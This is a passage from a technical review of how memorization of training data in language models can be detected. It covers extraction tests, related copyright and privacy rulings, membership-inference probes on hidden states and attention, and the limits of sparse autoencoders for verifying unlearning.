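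A failed attempt proves much less. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tested a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. As expected, no model could continue it. But no model could continue *The Duchess War* either. That 2012 novel is in Books3, a collection of pirated books that has circulated among AI developers for years. Because the test gave the same result for both novels, it can't show whether the models had memorized the older one.

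In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first Harry Potter chapter and refused to continue. When the researchers started again from the first sentence of each chapter, they recovered more text. The refusal had suppressed stored text without removing it, so an auditor who relied on the first run would have badly underestimated how much the model contained.

Sometimes a model fails to reproduce a book's wording but still reproduces some of its content. GPT-4.1 produced no passage from *A Game of Thrones* that counted as verbatim extraction, but it wrote scenes with the book's characters and plot in different words. Tests for verbatim extraction miss this kind of output, though it may still matter under copyright law.

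### What courts and regulators have asked to be shown

Courts and regulators have variously asked how a developer trained its model, what the model stores, and what someone could extract from it. Technical evidence on one of these questions may be useless for another.

*Bartz v. Anthropic* was mostly about how Anthropic trained its Claude models. Authors sued the company for using their books in training, and in June 2025 a federal court in California held that the training was fair use, an exception to copyright under US law. Ertan and colleagues point out that the decision relied entirely on documents and Anthropic's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model's behavior. The model's outputs might have mattered if the plaintiffs had proved that any contained copied text. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the judges in *Bartz* and in a similar case against Meta both noted that the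 plaintiffs had no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their works. Anthropic agreed to settle in September 2025, before any appeals court had reviewed the fair-use ruling.

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. It argued that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them in response to simple questions, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary, *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). On November 11, 2025, the Regional Court of Munich largely ruled for GEMA. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court was convinced that versions 4 and 4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and that it held this storage to be a reproduction under copyright law.

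However, the evidence that the model had stored the lyrics came from its outputs, and nobody had to locate them in the weights. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court compared the lyrics in the training data with those in ChatGPT's answers and ruled out chance because the texts were too long and complex. Ahmed and colleagues use the same reasoning.

Complying with the ruling may be harder than proving the infringement. The court accepted that developers can't easily remove training data from a finished model, but it still made them responsible for preventing further infringements. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests output filters, licenses or retraining as possible responses. But a filter only suppresses the lyrics. If the stored copy is an infringement, a filtered model still contains an infringing copy, and the developer would need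 some way to show that the copy is gone. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), a Swiss law firm. The appeal was still pending on July 31, 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report published that day on a German music site.

That day the Munich court ruled for GEMA again, this time against the music generator Suno over six songs including "Mambo No. 5". The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store a work imperfectly. The court heard some academic research on extraction and reasoned that a model contains a copy if someone can get the original out of it. It also had direct evidence about training, because Suno admitted using "Forever Young" during development. This ruling isn't final either.

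A British judge reached the opposite result a week before the OpenAI ruling. Getty Images had sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, as Tobitt (2025) reported. The remaining copyright question was whether the model was an "infringing copy". In *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, Wilkins (2025) reports that the court accepted that an intangible thing can be an infringing copy. But the judge concluded that a model isn't one if it has never contained or copied protected works, according to Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*.

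The British and German rulings conflict less than they seem to. Both courts asked whether the model stores the work, but they considered different models and evidence. Getty is appealing the British ruling, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) announced the hearing before the Court of Appeal. Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy even if it contains no actual copy. If Getty wins, how a model was trained would matter more in the UK, and proof that it stores the work would matter less.

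The EU's Court of Justice may not settle the matter soon. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher claims that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's news articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose opinions advise the court but don't bind it, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training. One reason was that there was no evidence that Google had trained on these articles, according to the press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). Szpunar still discusses training in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) and takes the view that it involves reproducing protected works, but he warns that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional.

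*Like Company* also illustrates a problem with testing deployed chatbots. Gemini can fetch web pages while answering a question, so if its answer copies a news article, the text may have come from a fetched page rather than from the model's weights. An auditor has to turn this feature off or confirm it wasn't used before treating the output as evidence of memorization.

Data protection law applies a different test. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set it out in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider every means that the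 developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They decide case by case, partly from the developer's documentation, which can include tests of how well the model resists extraction and membership inference.

This test covers both the model's contents and its outputs, but the result depends on what people can recover. A model might still count as anonymous if its weights encode a phone number that nobody could realistically extract. The same number could become a problem if the developer published the weights, because more people would have the means to extract it.

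### Who has the access each method needs

The people who most want to know what a model contains usually have little access to it. Ertan and colleagues analyze a hypothetical copyright dispute in which the accuser has the disputed text and can query the model, while the developer holds the model and the training data. The judge sees none of the training data. They consider this realistic because trade secrets, privacy law and contracts may keep the data hidden even during a lawsuit.

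They do give the accuser access to token probabilities, which accusers often don't have in practice. Ahmed and colleagues got only text from the four commercial models, so they couldn't compute a loss or an extraction probability.

| Method | What the tester needs | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction by prompting | Queries and a copy of the text | Anyone with an account |
| Loss-based membership tests and extraction probabilities | Token probabilities for the text | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
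| Ranking a canary against decoys | Token probabilities and the owner's secret string | The text's owner and the developer together |
| LiRA | Token probabilities, similar training data and the means to train many models | In practice, the developer |
| Linear probes, the logit lens and sparse features | The weights, plus labeled texts for a probe or a trained SAE for features | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
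| Relearning test | The weights and some of the forgotten text | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
| Comparison before and after unlearning | Both versions of the model | The developer, if it kept the old version |
| Comparison with a reference model | The retain set and the original training setup | The developer |

A regulator that could inspect the weights and training records could run tests that no plaintiff can run alone, and could check many of the developer's claims directly. But more access doesn't always produce better proof, since seeing the hidden states would not give membership inference a reliable false positive rate.

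The most informative way to verify unlearning is to compare the model with its version from before unlearning, but that version still contains the content the developer was supposed to delete. The auditor also needs at least part of the deleted text to know what to look for. A developer that promptly destroys both complies more fully with the deletion request but makes its compliance harder to verify. An independent auditor could hold the old model and the text for a short time, but someone would have to decide whether the law allows this.

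No court or regulator is publicly known to have relied on sparse features, or on any other reading of hidden states, as evidence that a model memorized a text or that unlearning erased it. No AI company is known to have offered them such evidence. In the Munich cases, it was enough that the works could be extracted from the model's outputs. Internal evidence would matter more if a developer blocked those outputs and then claimed that the model no longer stored the work. An outsider who could only query the model couldn't tell whether that was true, and a court would have to order access to the weights before an expert could examine the hidden states.

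## Classifiers that read memorization from hidden states

Several research groups have trained classifiers to detect training data or memorized text from a model's whole hidden states or attention patterns, without using a sparse autoencoder. Like tests based on a model's outputs, these classifiers can rely on differences in date or subject between the texts, so their scores need the same checks.

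### A probe at every layer

*LUMIA* (Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to probe for membership layer by layer. An earlier study had probed a single layer, and only in models fine-tuned for the experiment, while *LUMIA* used open models as released. It runs each text through the model, averages the hidden states over all tokens to get one vector per layer, and trains a separate classifier on each layer's vectors. The paper calls these classifiers linear probes, but they are small neural networks that can also learn nonlinear patterns.

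The probes' AUROC was on average 15.7% higher than that of earlier methods, a relative gain that would raise a score of 0.60 to about 0.69. However, many of the datasets separate members from non-members by date, and for these the comparison includes blind baselines.

| Dataset split by date | LUMIA's AUROC | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.99 | 0.987 |
| Gutenberg (books) | 0.98 | 0.964 |
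| Temporal Wiki | 0.93 | 0.799 |
| ArXiv, one month | 0.93 | 0.684 |
| Temporal ArXiv | 0.86 | 0.756 |

On the first two sets, the probe barely beats the blind baseline. Its larger leads on the other three are harder to interpret. Hidden states represent a text's subject and period much better than simple text statistics do, so a probe could beat a blind baseline just by better distinguishing old text from new. Running the same probe on a comparable model trained on neither group would help check this, because any accuracy above chance there could only come from differences between the two groups of texts.

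MIMIR doesn't split its texts by date, but the choice of non-members matters there too. The benchmark discards non-members that share too many n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) with the training data. The loosest filter in the comparison allows overlap of up to 80% of a text's 13-grams, and the strictest allows only 20% of its 7-grams. A strict filter leaves non-members that look unlike the training data, which makes them easy to spot for the wrong reason. These are the results for a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model:

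| MIMIR subset | LUMIA, loosest filter | Best of four output attacks, loosest filter | LUMIA, strictest filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.570 | 0.578 | 0.690 |
| GitHub | 0.770 | 0.690 | 0.930 |
| PubMed | 0.580 | 0.559 | 0.980 |
| Pile CC (web pages) | 0.600 | 0.582 | 0.660 |
| ArXiv | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.800 |
| Mathematics | 0.600 | 0.514 | 0.950 |
| Hacker News | 0.584 | 0.549 | 0.690 |

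On PubMed, a stricter filter raised the score from 0.58 to 0.98 with the same model. Under the loosest filter, LUMIA beats the best output attack by an average of only about 0.03 on the six subsets other than GitHub. The probes also have a small advantage on every subset, because Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues report the best layer, apparently chosen on the same held-out texts used to score it. With 200 texts in each test group, a useless classifier's AUROC typically varies by about 0.03 in a single run, so the best of several dozen layers will tend to score above 0.5 by chance. Most of the attacks do unusually well on GitHub, either because its two groups still differ in content or because the model memorized more of the code.

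The researchers also probed LLaVA-OneVision, which takes both images and text, using the official training and test splits of seven datasets. The AUROC reached 0.99 on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, but only 0.57 on Magpie, the one dataset without images.

### Attention patterns and gradient steps

Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) use attention weights instead of hidden states in *AttenMIA*. They expect a model's attention to be more focused and consistent on text it was trained on.

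Some of their measurements describe how attention changes between layers. A model computes attention in many parallel units called heads, and the researchers compare each head's pattern with that of the corresponding head in the next layer. One measurement is how far the center of attention moves. If a token splits its attention equally between positions 2 and 6, the center is 4. If the center is 5 in the next layer, it has moved by 1. Other measurements describe how much the attention changes when the researchers drop or replace some tokens, or put unrelated text in front. A small neural network then learns to use these measurements to separate members from non-members.

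On 32-token excerpts from WikiMIA, the version based on changes between layers averaged an AUROC of 0.990 across five models and caught 87% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. ReCaLL, the best output attack in the comparison, had an AUROC of 0.901 and caught 17.5% of members at the same false positive rate. But a blind baseline reached 0.987 on WikiMIA in LUMIA's comparison, so an AUROC of 0.990 is almost no evidence about the model.

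On MIMIR, the version based on disturbed texts averaged 0.87 with Pythia-6.9B, against 0.70 for an attack that uses perplexity, the exponential of the loss. This was probably an easy version of the benchmark, with non-members chosen by a strict filter. The perplexity attack scored 0.86 on the mathematics subset, while in LUMIA's comparison the loss scored 0.485 there under the loosest filter and 0.921 under the strictest. The Pile CC result is more interesting. AttenMIA reached 0.71 on that subset, and no output attack did better than 0.54. A blind baseline on the same texts would show how much of that lead comes from the model.

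It is also unclear why the method works. Zaree and colleagues first predict that disturbing a text shifts the model's attention more for members than for non-members, but later describe members' attention as more stable. A trained classifier can use a difference in either direction, so its accuracy doesn't support one explanation over the other.

In *G-Drift MIA*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) alter the model slightly by taking one gradient-ascent step on the candidate text, as if starting to unlearn it. They record the loss, the model's raw score for the correct token, and the component of the hidden state along one random direction, each before and after the step. They also record the distance the hidden state moved. A logistic regression then classifies the text from these seven numbers.

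The researchers report that this substantially outperforms output attacks, but the test has a serious flaw. They fine-tuned the models on the members, which are questions with true answers. The non-members are questions about events after the model's training, or questions with false answers. A model with reasonable general knowledge already gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Madrid" as the capital of France, even without fine-tuning on that question, so the classifier may be separating true answers from false ones.

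### A direct comparison with the loss

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) handled these problems more carefully in *From Representation to Readout*. They trained linear probes at each layer and counted a probe as informative only if it beat a blind baseline and the same probe trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance.

Their highest score came from Qwen2-7B on Hallinan and colleagues' harder version of WikiMIA, where the probe's AUROC peaked at 0.78 around layer 20, well above the blind baseline. Most output tests in Yin and colleagues' experiments scored at or below chance on that benchmark. Some of the probe's advantage may come from date differences rather than memorization, because the paired articles still differ in date and a probe may recognize recent events more readily than a classifier based on word counts.

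The scores were much lower for Tulu 3, an open model with published post-training data (data used after the main round of training, for example to teach a model to follow instructions). The members came from two parts of that data, and the non-members were held-out texts. At the second-to-last layer, the probes reached 0.553 on Aya, a multilingual set of instructions, and 0.605 on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations. One would expect this drop if dates explained much of the 0.78, although the model and the stage of training also differ.

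Dai and colleagues also compared a probe with the loss on the same randomly divided texts. They fine-tuned Tulu 2, an older 7-billion-parameter model, on some problems from Olympia Math and held out others. The probe's AUROC was between 0.30 and 0.55, depending on the layer, which was about the same as before fine-tuning. The loss reached 0.61. With only 32 members and 32 non-members per run, a single AUROC has a standard error of about 0.07, so the result doesn't prove that the loss is better, but it gives no reason to prefer the probe.

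Probes also have the advantage of labeled training texts, which output attacks usually lack. For most of its datasets, LUMIA trains on about 1,600 labeled texts, while a loss attack needs only a threshold. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on the same labels but using only token probabilities. The papers also mostly test output attacks that need little compute, rather than LiRA, which uses 128 comparison models. None of the hidden-state classifiers has yet been shown to beat a strong output test on equal terms, though LUMIA's small lead under the loosest filter comes closest.

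### What a model encodes and what it uses

A membership probe gets only one label per text, which may be why Dai and colleagues' probe did so poorly on 64 texts. But each text contains many tokens, so they also measured how well hidden states predict the text's own next tokens. They use three estimates of the next token:

- The null estimate uses only how often each token occurs in the dataset and ignores the hidden state.
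- A linear probe trained for the purpose predicts the next token from the hidden state at layer ℓ.
- The logit lens predicts the next token from that same hidden state.

Dai and colleagues compare the three estimates' losses on the true token and average the differences over many tokens:

D(ℓ) = average of (null loss − probe loss)

U(ℓ) = average of (null loss − lens loss)

G(ℓ) = D(ℓ) − U(ℓ)

The decodable information score, D, measures how much a linear probe can recover about the next token from the hidden state. The used information score, U, measures how much the model's own output layer can recover from the same state. The gap, G, is D minus U, the information that the probe can recover but the output layer can't yet decode. Suppose the true token has a probability of 0.001 under the null estimate, 0.1 under the probe and 0.01 under the output layer. The losses are 6.9, 2.3 and 4.6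 nats, so D is 6.9 − 2.3 = 4.6, U is 6.9 − 4.6 = 2.3, and G is 4.6 − 2.3 = 2.3.

In an unmodified model, D is already positive in early layers, while U starts below zero and catches up later. A large gap between them in an early layer is therefore normal and isn't evidence of concealment. Dai and colleagues instead compare how much training changes the scores for members and non-members. If training raises U by 0.3 nats on members and by 0.1 on non-members, the membership-specific effect is 0.2 nats.

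Ordinary fine-tuning raised both D and U more for members than for non-members, and the effects grew with repeated passes over the data. Yin and colleagues' attacks, ADRA and ADRA+, which train a copy of the model to reconstruct candidate texts, instead lowered U by as much as 0.83 nats in later layers. With ADRA+, U fell less for members, so at the final layer it was higher for members than for non-members, by 0.18 nats on AIME problems and 0.20 on Olympia Math. D barely changed for members relative to non-members. The attack therefore seems to reveal membership by changing how the model uses information it already encodes, a process the researchers call readout.

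However, at layer 8, D rose by about 0.02 nats more for members on AIME, and the confidence interval excluded zero, so the attack may also have stored a little information. D is also only a lower bound, because a linear probe misses information encoded nonlinearly. The distinction between U and D is still useful for evaluating unlearning, because lowering U on a forget set while leaving D unchanged would indicate suppression.

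In another experiment, membership affected the model's accuracy but not these scores. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B by reinforcement learning on 640 mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers without using the written solutions. They drew 64 of the problems from the MATH-500 benchmark and held out another 64 for comparison. Accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the members and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the non-members. The loss on the written solutions separated the two groups no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.494. After two passes of ordinary fine-tuning on those solutions, the AUROC was 0.908.

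D and U also changed only slightly more for members than for non-members, by 0.002 and 0.028 nats respectively. Both scores measure information about the written solutions, which this training never used. An internal test, like an output test, can therefore miss the effects of training if it measures the wrong thing.

### Holding out one memorized text at a time

The probes so far look for membership. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, ask whether memorized texts have something in common in the hidden states, whatever their content. A probe that separates one memorized string from other strings can't answer this, because it only has to recognize that string. They therefore test the probe on a memorized text that it did not train on:

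1. They choose texts that the model finds very probable, such as the MIT and Apache software licenses and "lorem ipsum" filler. For Pythia-70M, the average log-probability must be above −2.0 nats per token.
2. For each text, they write two paraphrases in a similar style that the model finds much less probable. The second paraphrase of the MIT license begins "Authorization is hereby withheld, universally and permanently".
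3. They put each of 24 neutral openings before every text and record the hidden state of the last token at each layer.
4. They set one memorized text aside, along with its paraphrases. They train a linear probe to separate the remaining memorized texts from their first paraphrases, then test it on the ones they set aside. They repeat this for each memorized text.
5. They run the same procedure on the first paraphrases against the second. The model has memorized neither, so this measures how well a probe can separate two sets of text for reasons unrelated to memorization.
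6. They repeat step 4 with shuffled training labels, which should give an accuracy of about 0.5.

The result they care about is the gap between the accuracies in steps 4 and 5. For Pythia-70M, which has six layers, the protocol gave these accuracies with eight memorized texts:

| Layer | Shuffled labels | Paraphrase vs. paraphrase | Memorized vs. paraphrase | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.471 | 0.533 | 0.648 | +0.116 |
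| 2 | 0.375 | 0.568 | 0.875 | +0.307 |
| 3 | 0.477 | 0.503 | 0.794 | +0.291 |
| 4 | 0.526 | 0.494 | 0.924 | +0.430 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0.488 | 0.891 | +0.403 |
| 6 | 0.549 | 0.455 | 0.992 | +0.537 |

The average gap is +0.347. It was +0.191 for GPT-2 Medium with seven texts and +0.297 for Mistral-7B with five. These are very few texts, and the 24 openings don't make them more varied.

Rupa and Andy also ran the protocol on a Pythia-70M with random weights, which has memorized nothing and so serves as a kind of blind baseline. On a slightly smaller set of seven texts, its average gap was +0.188, against +0.323 for the trained model. Nearly three fifths of the gap therefore appears without any training. Even a random network's hidden states depend on its input tokens, and the memorized texts evidently differ from their paraphrases in some consistent way.

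The two models differ more when compared layer by layer. The random model's gap peaks at +0.327 in the first layer and falls to −0.042 in the sixth, while the trained model's reaches +0.643 in the fourth and is still +0.241 in the sixth. Rupa and Andy therefore base their claims on the deeper layers, which is reasonable but makes the average gaps a poor summary of the evidence. They report the random-model control only for Pythia-70M, so the other two models' averages may also include a gap that would appear without training.

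A second experiment used texts known to be in the training data. Rupa and Andy took 4,000 documents from the Pile, Pythia's training set, and ranked them by how often the model's most probable token was correct. The top 30 served as the memorized texts, and documents from the bottom served as the two control sets. The model got 98% of tokens right in the memorized texts and 35% in the controls. The gap peaked at +0.413 in the third layer, with an accuracy of 0.965. Shuffled labels gave 0.556 on average, which is above 0.5 because this analysis counts a consistently wrong probe as informative.

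All the documents in this experiment, including the controls, were in the training data. The experiment therefore tests whether the probe can separate training text that the model reproduces well from training text that it doesn't. The probe can't be detecting membership in the training data, and dates or sources outside that data can't explain its success. The memorized documents are not very varied, however, since 28 of the 30 came from GitHub.

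### Memorized text or merely predictable text

These experiments can show that memorized texts share a linear pattern in the hidden states, but high accuracy doesn't mean that the probe beats an output test. Rupa and Andy used the model's own probabilities to choose the memorized texts, so in the first experiment a threshold on log-probability perfectly separates them from their first paraphrases. In the second, the share of correctly predicted tokens does the same. Because the labels come from an output test, no probe could do better.

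The pattern might also reflect predictability more than memorization. Dentan and colleagues found that Pythia can complete some texts correctly because their openings largely determine their endings. Such texts are common in code and boilerplate, and ranking documents by correctly predicted tokens doesn't exclude them.

One of Rupa and Andy's controls illustrates this worry. Their GPT-2 Medium probe classified a set of code snippets as memorized, although they were meant to be non-memorized. Several were probable enough to pass the threshold for memorized text, so Rupa and Andy count the classification as a correct detection. But a probe that detects only predictability would flag the same snippets. To rule this out, the researchers would need equally predictable texts that the model never trained on, as in Cooper and colleagues' matched comparison.

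In another control, the same probe classified only 14.9% of 19 non-memorized legal passages as memorized, so it isn't just detecting legal language. For Pythia-70M, Rupa and Andy also built 12 pairs of memorized and control continuations with the same opening and a similar mix of tokens. Accuracy on these pairs was between 0.59 and 0.73, which is above chance but far below the 0.992 in the main experiment. This suggests that differences in wording contribute a lot to the main result.

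### Removing the probe's direction

A trained linear probe has a weight vector, which is a direction in the space of hidden states. To find out whether the model needs that direction to recall memorized text, Rupa and Andy removed it. If w is the direction scaled to length 1, the change to each hidden state h is

h′ = h − (h · w) w

For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the hidden state (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). They removed a direction in this way from every token's hidden state at the fourth layer of Pythia-70M, then let the rest of the model run as usual.

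The gap at that layer fell from +0.643 to +0.161, but recall barely changed. No memorized text's log-probability moved by more than 0.116 nats per token, so the average token became at most about 11% less probable. Over 50 tokens, a drop of that size per token would make the whole text about 330 times less probable, so exact extraction could get noticeably harder even though the model still clearly favors the memorized text.

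An earlier version of the paper, from May 2026, reports that the signal was partly back one layer after the removal and fully back two layers after it. The later layers must have rebuilt it from information that the removal didn't touch. In another test, Rupa and Andy subtracted a multiple of the probe's direction, w, from the hidden states and compared the effect with subtracting a random direction. With a small multiple, recall fell by 0.19 nats per token for w and 0.18 for the random direction. With twice that multiple, it fell by 0.95 and 0.75.

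The probe's direction therefore indicates memorization, but the model can recall the text largely without it. This matters for verifying unlearning because a developer could remove the direction while the model still retains the text. But the experiment doesn't show that recall is independent of the information the probe detects, since the model may encode that information in several directions and need only one of them.

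In the earlier version, Rupa and Andy also report that the probe doesn't transfer to a secret added by fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Pythia-70M until it had memorized the sentence "The launch code for Project Orion is 88492", then tested whether a probe trained on the licenses and other naturally memorized texts could separate this sentence from a matched decoy. The probe's accuracy averaged about 0.50 across the six layers, although the model gave the secret a very high probability.

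Rupa and Andy conclude that pre-training and rapid fine-tuning leave different traces. Another possible explanation is that the probe relies partly on differences in wording, which a closely matched decoy largely removes. Either explanation is a problem for auditors who want to use a single probe, because one that works on software licenses could miss a phone number that a model learned during fine-tuning. Testing a probe on planted secrets also may not show how well it detects text from pre-training.

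## Whether sparse features keep the evidence of training

An SAE computes its features from hidden states, so the features can help detect memorized text only if the encoding preserves the evidence of training.

### Splitting each hidden state in two

*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, listed for ICML 2026, provides the most direct test. The researchers split each hidden state of a fine-tuned model into the SAE reconstruction and the SAE error, then trained a membership detector on each. In controlled experiments with Pythia models, using only the reconstruction made detection worse, and using the error recovered much of the lost performance. The error also worked better than the reconstruction in all ten model-SAE pairs, which covered six architecture families.

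The researchers tested whether simpler differences between members and non-members could explain this pattern. Text length, activation vector length and a blind baseline based on word counts did not explain it. A test with shuffled labels indicated that chance did not explain it either.

Only the abstract is public, and it gives no AUROC figures, so outsiders can't tell how much evidence the reconstruction loses. Sparse features would still be useful to an auditor if AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.90, but not if it fell from 0.70 to 0.55.

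The detectors also used the reconstruction rather than the list of feature activations, f, and the two are not quite equivalent. A linear detector with weights w, applied to the reconstruction, computes

w · (W_dec f + b_dec) = (W_decᵀ w) · f + constant

So every linear detector on the reconstruction has an equivalent linear detector on the features. The reverse doesn't hold, because the feature vector f has many more entries than the reconstruction. A detector trained directly on features might do somewhat better than these results suggest, but it couldn't use anything the encoder had dropped.

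### Why a rare string gets no feature

Training an SAE minimizes its error averaged over a huge number of tokens, so a feature that rarely activates contributes very little. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work this out in a simplified model. They assume that a hidden state is a sum of separate components, and that component i is present on a share pᵢ of tokens. If the SAE has no feature for a component, it incurs a loss of 1 whenever that component occurs. If it has one, it incurs only a small sparsity penalty, λ. Adding a feature for component i therefore lowers the average loss by

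pᵢ × (1 − λ)

The best SAE with N features then covers the N most frequent components and ignores the rest.

Suppose a 50-token string occurs once in every billion tokens of the SAE's training data. A feature that activated on every token of the string would activate 50 times per billion tokens, while a feature that activates on one token in ten thousand would activate 100,000 times. If each activation reduced squared error by the same amount, the string's feature would reduce the total by 1/2,000 as much. To match the other feature, it would have to reduce squared error by 2,000 times as much per activation, which requires a component about 45 times as long.

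Real SAEs show a similar dependence on frequency. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in 2024, looked for features representing particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods in SAEs for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. An SAE was more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency exceeded roughly one divided by the number of live features (those that ever activate). By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs about a billion live features. The largest SAE in the study had 34 million features, about 12 million of them live. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

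Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, found the same bias in single tokens. In a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, reconstruction error was lower for more common tokens and, to a lesser extent, for more common token pairs. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. They didn't test long memorized strings, but nearly all such strings are far rarer than these pairs.

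The simplified model may even overestimate how well SAEs represent components. Some components vary continuously, like positions on a circle, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss by using more and more features to represent them. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an SAE with 100 million features represented only 3 million distinct components. They don't know whether SAEs for real language models waste features this way.

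Some memorized text, such as a popular software license, may still be common enough to get its own features. An auditor could also make suspect text common enough by training an SAE on data that repeats it many times. And *Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the reconstruction can contain information about a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. But such combinations describe a text's subject, which is the same whether or not the model trained on the text.

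The most important exception would be a general feature for familiar text, which would activate on every memorized passage. It could therefore activate often enough to be worth including even though each passage is rare. Rupa and Andy's finding that different memorized texts share a linear pattern makes such a feature conceivable, although the pattern may partly reflect how predictable the texts are. The results on SAE error suggest that even if such features exist, they miss a good deal of the evidence.

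### Structure in the SAE error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) showed in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the SAE error is far from random noise. A detector might therefore find something in it. They collected about 247,000 hidden states each from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear function of the hidden state explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and in most cases 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Larger SAEs also made their largest errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

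Engels and colleagues then split the error into a part that a linear function can predict and a part that it can't. The predictable part shrinks as SAEs get larger, which suggests that it contains features a larger SAE would learn. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stays about the same size if the number of active features per token is fixed. When they trained new SAEs on the unpredictable part, the reconstructions were worse and the features were harder to interpret.

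A large enough SAE might capture the evidence of training if that evidence is in the predictable part, but making the SAE larger probably won't help if it is in the unpredictable part. Engels and colleagues didn't study memorization, but training a membership detector on each part separately would be a straightforward way to test where the evidence is.

### Changes that fine-tuning makes

Apart from rarity, an SAE might miss evidence of fine-tuning because it was trained on the original model. Researchers often reuse such an SAE after fine-tuning, which may have changed the hidden states in directions that the SAE's dictionary lacks.

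In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) tested whether SAEs could reconstruct the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's hidden states. He fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B with LoRA on 10,000 instruction-answer pairs. For each token, he subtracted the original model's hidden state from the fine-tuned model's and passed the difference through an SAE from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for the original Gemma 2 models. The reconstruction error was between 1.13 and 2.46 times as long as the difference, so an SAE that always output zero would have done better. New SAEs trained on the differences had errors 46% to 86% smaller.

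However, the comparison is unfair to the original SAE. Its thresholds and constant terms are suited to whole hidden states, so it may garble the difference between two states even if it reconstructs both well. A fairer test would reconstruct the two hidden states separately and then subtract one reconstruction from the other.

Prasanth K also compared the directions in the new dictionaries with those in Gemma Scope, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median similarity between a new direction and its closest match was about 0.066. He takes this as evidence that fine-tuning uses different directions. But in a space with 3,584 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions also has a median similarity of about 0.066. Perhaps training left many of the new SAE's features unused, in which case their directions would be weak evidence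 about fine-tuning.

Other studies found that existing dictionaries do detect the effects of fine-tuning. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports that hidden states before and after fine-tuning have very high cosine similarity, but the features of an SAE trained on the original model differ significantly between them. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues) notes that SAEs trained on base models also work well on chat models, and proposes that the features remain relevant after fine-tuning but their distribution changes.

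These results are compatible with sparse features losing membership evidence. Teaching a model to follow instructions changes its behavior on almost every prompt, so common features are likely to reflect the change. A single document in the fine-tuning data may change the hidden states only slightly, and mostly when the model processes that document.

### Different dictionaries from the same data

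An auditor who ties a memorized text to a feature would want other auditors to be able to find the same feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, and counted the pair as shared if the two encoder directions and the two decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared for SAEs with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, and 42% for smaller SAEs on Pythia-160M.

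No other run found the features that activated least often. This is bad for detecting memorization, because a feature for one rare text would be among them. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest activations were less stable than those that use ReLU and a penalty on total activation.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the features that fail to reappear in other training runs. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and called a feature unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs, and stable if it reappeared in at least 95%. Unstable features activated on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Unstable features also responded more to exact strings. Automatically generated descriptions used the word "substring" for 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones.

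But the unstable features seem to capture some real structure. Together they cover similar regions of hidden-state space in every run, though each SAE divides those regions differently. A claim about one such feature may therefore fail to replicate with another SAE, even though a probe that combines many features from the same region would give similar results.

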